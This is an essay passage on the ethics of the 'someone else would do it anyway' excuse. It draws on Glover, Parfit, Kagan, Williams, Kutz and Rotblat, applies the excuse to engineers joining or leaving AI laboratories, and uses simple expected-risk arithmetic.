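The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation in Glover, 2003). In one example, a scientist takes a job improving chemical weapons. He admits that his country should not do this research but says that somebody else would take the job if he didn't. Glover notes that a hired killer could say the same. Most people would not accept the excuse from a killer, but Glover thinks it is very hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

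### Whether a replacement would do the same

Suppose an engineer's work at an AI laboratory would raise the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. If she refuses the job, there is a 90% chance that someone whose work adds the same risk takes it, and a 10% chance that nobody does. Her refusal therefore lowers the expected risk by a tenth of a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, her refusal prevents 1,000 expected deaths.

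The formula for a country that acts alone, N = D(1 − L) + F, also applies to her. Her cut, D, is one point and her leakage rate, L, is 0.9. The excuse that "someone else will do it" works only if L is exactly 1, and people who use it have usually not checked.

Replacement also takes time. If the laboratory needs three months to fill the post, the refusal might delay its project by a month. That delay makes a catastrophe less likely only if somebody uses the month well, for instance to finish a safety test. The replacement also has to leave another job, and if that job was at a rival laboratory, the rival now has a vacancy.

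The excuse is much stronger if the replacement would be more careless. The table shows the expected risk, in percentage points, if the engineer refuses. If she accepts, the risk is 1.0.

| Replacement's danger | Someone replaces her 5 times in 10 | Someone replaces her 9 times in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as hers | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 times hers | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| Twice hers | 1.0 | 1.8 |

If someone else would take the job nine times in ten when an applicant declines it, that person has to be only about 11% more dangerous than she is before her taking it becomes the safer choice. An applicant can easily imagine a difference that small. Most applicants probably consider themselves more careful than the competition, and many of them must be wrong. Skill also matters. If she takes 20% less risk for each step of progress than her replacement would, but makes 30% more progress, she adds about 4%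 more danger than he would.

### Whether one person's part changes anything

Others excuse themselves by saying their own part is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one plate of beans. The next week, each takes a single bean from every plate. Since nobody can notice one missing bean, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as reprinted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), but the villagers have again lost their whole lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm.

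This is a good answer to an engineer who says her code is a tiny part of a large model, but it doesn't answer one who says someone else would have written the same code.

Derek Parfit came closer to that problem in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter makes him worse off, because the other would have killed him anyway. Parfit's solution is that they harm him together, and that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Parfit's case differs from the engineer's because the second gunman actually fires, while the next applicant would have taken the job only if the engineer had refused it.

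Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, doubts that group duties settle what one member should do. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011), he considers the chance that a single act matters. A butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, so only every 25th customer triggers a new order. A shopper who doesn't know her place in the sequence has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer. Her expected effect is one chicken, the same as if the butcher had ordered each bird separately.

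The philosopher Mark Budolfson objected in 2019 that the expected effect can be far smaller than the average effect. Shops and suppliers waste some stock and keep some in reserve, which can absorb a small change in sales before it reaches a farm. A project with plenty of applicants can absorb a small change in the same way.

Suppose a dangerous project goes ahead if at least 60 of 100 engineers accept jobs on it. One engineer's choice decides the matter only if exactly 59 of the other 99 accept. If each of them has a 90% chance of accepting, the chance that exactly 59 do is less than one in a trillion. If each has a 60% chance, it is about 8%, eight times the 1% she would have if influence were divided equally among the 100 engineers. Budolfson's objection is therefore right about projects that are in no danger of failing, but an individual can matter more than average when a project is close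 to having too few engineers. A laboratory with thousands of applicants is probably far from that point, though a team that depends on a few specialists may not be.

Kagan also warns against dividing the result by the number of people, using another of Parfit's examples. Five people save 25 lives when four could have saved them all. If each claims five lives, the fifth could justify joining the group instead of saving a stranger whom nobody else will help. The warning applies to safety researchers at AI companies. If an equally good colleague would otherwise fill their post nine times in ten, they can claim only about a tenth of the good they do there.

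Glover answers the chemist by counting the other effects of refusing the job. The chemist could do useful research instead. Turning the job down on principle might make such work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and secretly worked slowly, he would have to lie constantly, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life. Small refusals can also build on one another, in what Glover calls a spiral. But Glover admits that a chemist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and no other prospects, might do more good by taking the job.

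### Whether taking part can be wrong anyway

Suppose that an equally dangerous replacement would start the same day and that refusing would have no side effects. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course at Pomona College, summarises Glover's view that an action is not wrong if it would make no difference.

Bernard Williams disagreed in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He imagined George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and cannot find work. An older colleague offers him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague knows that if George refuses, another chemist will take the post and pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian would tell George to accept, since the research would then go more slowly and his family would have an income.

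Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He argued that a theory treats a person as only a means of producing results if it requires him to drop the commitments he lives by whenever other people's plans change which action has the best results. Williams also rejected the theory's implication that George is as responsible for what the zealous chemist would do as for his own actions.

Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be accountable for an outcome even if they made no difference to it. He discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single airman affected the outcome much. Kutz thought each airman was still accountable for what the group did because he intended to contribute to it. On this view, an engineer who knowingly helps build a dangerous model shares responsibility for the result, even if the laboratory could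 easily have replaced her.

Glover gives the consequentialist reply. He calls the refuser's position the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's line that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover has four objections to it:

- **Other people pay for clean hands.** In another of Williams's examples, soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives, and a visitor called Jim can save 19 of them by shooting one himself. If he refuses, he keeps his integrity and all 20 die.
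- **Strong feelings can mislead.** An atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty for staying in bed on Sunday, and he would be right to ignore it.
- **The principle assumes that doing harm is worse than allowing it.** Many people believe this, but Glover thinks the usual arguments for it are weak.
- **People confuse admiring a person with approving of an act.** We might admire Jim if he simply couldn't bring himself to shoot. We would admire him less if he explained that he had read an article on integrity.

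These objections are strongest against George's refusal, because his replacement would make matters worse. They are much weaker against Kutz's view, which concerns what participants must answer for. An engineer could decide that staying is the safer choice and still owe the public a warning about the work and help in repairing any damage, even if someone else would otherwise have done it.

### Rotblat and the German bomb

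The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 because he feared that someone else was building an atomic bomb. Allied scientists reasoned that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. According to *The Early Days of Pugwash*, a history of the scientists' movement against nuclear weapons, Germany had practically abandoned its bomb project by 1942.

Rotblat did not know that. He later said he had doubted from the start whether his presence was justified, but could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life, records that when he learned the truth towards the end of 1944, he decided his presence "was no longer justified" and went home to England. Holdren writes in *Retrospective*, an obituary of Rotblat in the journal *Science*, that no other scientist left the project on moral grounds. The work continued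 at the same pace after Germany surrendered.

The excuse was therefore false for about two years while thousands of people acted on it, and wartime secrecy kept them from checking. AI workers have better evidence that rivals exist, because Chinese laboratories publish their models. Rotblat's case is more useful for understanding what happens when the evidence changes. He had a specific reason for taking part and knew what fact would invalidate it, whereas most of his colleagues came to pursue the work for its own sake.

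His departure did not delay the bomb, which the United States tested about seven months later. It could not influence his colleagues much either, because the authorities told him not to discuss his reasons. According to *Rotblat* (2009), a blog post on the history of his movement, officials accused him of spying, and his belongings disappeared on the train journey home. But he spent the next 60 years campaigning against nuclear weapons, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. This is the kind of side effect Glover had in mind, and nobody could have quantified it in 1944.

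### Why AI researchers stay or leave

Unlike Glover's chemist, Anthropic's founders believed that taking part would change a great deal, because the people who would otherwise lead were less careful. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined in 2024 and led a research infrastructure team, calls this belief sincere in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He left around August, partly because he no longer felt sure that the company's existence made the world better off.

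The company has used the argument to explain why it would not stop alone. In February it dropped a promise to train a system only if it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. According to Fortune (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone".

Kaplan's claim requires more than the existence of competitors, because Anthropic's work also affects how fast they move. Zarkesh thinks the company has sped up the race by pushing the frontier, giving Chinese laboratories models to distil, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. If he is right, a halt by Anthropic would have slowed some of the competitors whose continued work was supposed to make a halt pointless.

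Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that it starts a "race to the top", in which safety techniques spread from the leading developers to the others. Zarkesh replies that this has not worked, because the company has alienated the people it hoped to influence, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report. But he credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next training run and moving many researchers to safety work. Neither man can prove his case, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic.

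Zarkesh's best point is that a company that justifies speed by distrusting its rivals has a reason to go on distrusting them, because the more charitable it becomes, "the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration". He says he saw how far this had shaped his own thinking only after he left. He also describes the company's strategy drifting from doubt about doing capabilities research at all, to staying near the frontier without speeding it up, to pushing towards self-improving AI.

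Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September. In his resignation thread, he wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He thought that pacing agreements between American laboratories had become more likely since the Hugging Face attack, but that the world was not on track to prevent a global race.

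Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had less to gain from his account than most insiders. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety so far, so his complaint is about the race itself. Colleagues who stayed have more money at stake. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees became millionaires when it sold shares in November. Their financial stake is a reason to check their estimates of how careless a replacement lab would be, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

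Some people stay at AI labs because they can change more from inside. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He favours voluntary slowing and binding rules. The replacement argument is weak for a chief scientist who can delay a training run, because he is not interchangeable with the next applicant. For the same reason, he is more responsible if the run goes ahead.

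David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October because he thought the company was failing to take enough care. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes OpenAI's reply that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". For a job like Robinson's, the argument that someone else will do the work can support leaving. If the work reduces danger, leaving needs justifying, and it is easier to justify when a good replacement is likely.

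Resignations may encourage one another, as in Glover's spirals. Mrinank Sharma, who headed a safeguards team at Anthropic, left in February, writing of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). After Coxon left, three researchers left Google DeepMind and another left Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato*. Robinson called his own resignation something of a cliché. The departures have brought publicity, and Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, but there is no sign yet that they have left any laboratory short of staff.

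### When everyone relies on the excuse

Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. If one laboratory closes and its staff and customers spread evenly among the other four, the chance for each of them might rise to 2.5%, and the overall chance would still be 9.6%. Every laboratory could then truthfully say that closing alone would change nothing, even though the risk would be zero if all five closed.

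If each of the five would be willing to stop once the others did, the excuse is true only because all of them rely on it. One company can try to break this pattern by making the first concession. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and are normally closely guarded. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, since OpenAI had no assurance that rivals would do the same, though he adds that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a pacing rule based on this measure. But a company cannot make its competitors respond, and one that waits too long for them may run out of money. Axios reports that executives and researchers are therefore asking governments to restrain the whole field.

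A government can restrict every laboratory in its country at once, which no single company or employee can do. Suppose three of the five laboratories are American and a law closes all three. If half of their danger moves to the two Chinese laboratories, the risk from each of those rises to 3.5% and the total falls to 6.9%. The replacement rate is 0.5 for the country, compared with 1 for a single company, because the law also binds the American rivals that would have taken over the work. The government can lower the rate further by controlling chips, setting conditions on sales or offering China a deal. An employee who refuses a job has none of these powers, so the argument that someone else will build it is more often sound for her than for her government.

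Integrity, however, gives a state less reason to act alone than it gives a person. George risks mainly his own income and his family's, but a government that refuses to take part in something dangerous also puts its citizens at risk. Glover makes a similar point about disarmament. A state that asked "what if everyone did that?" might decide to disarm, and could be destroyed if no other state did the same. A government therefore has to justify a unilateral limit on AI by how much danger it expects the limit to remove.
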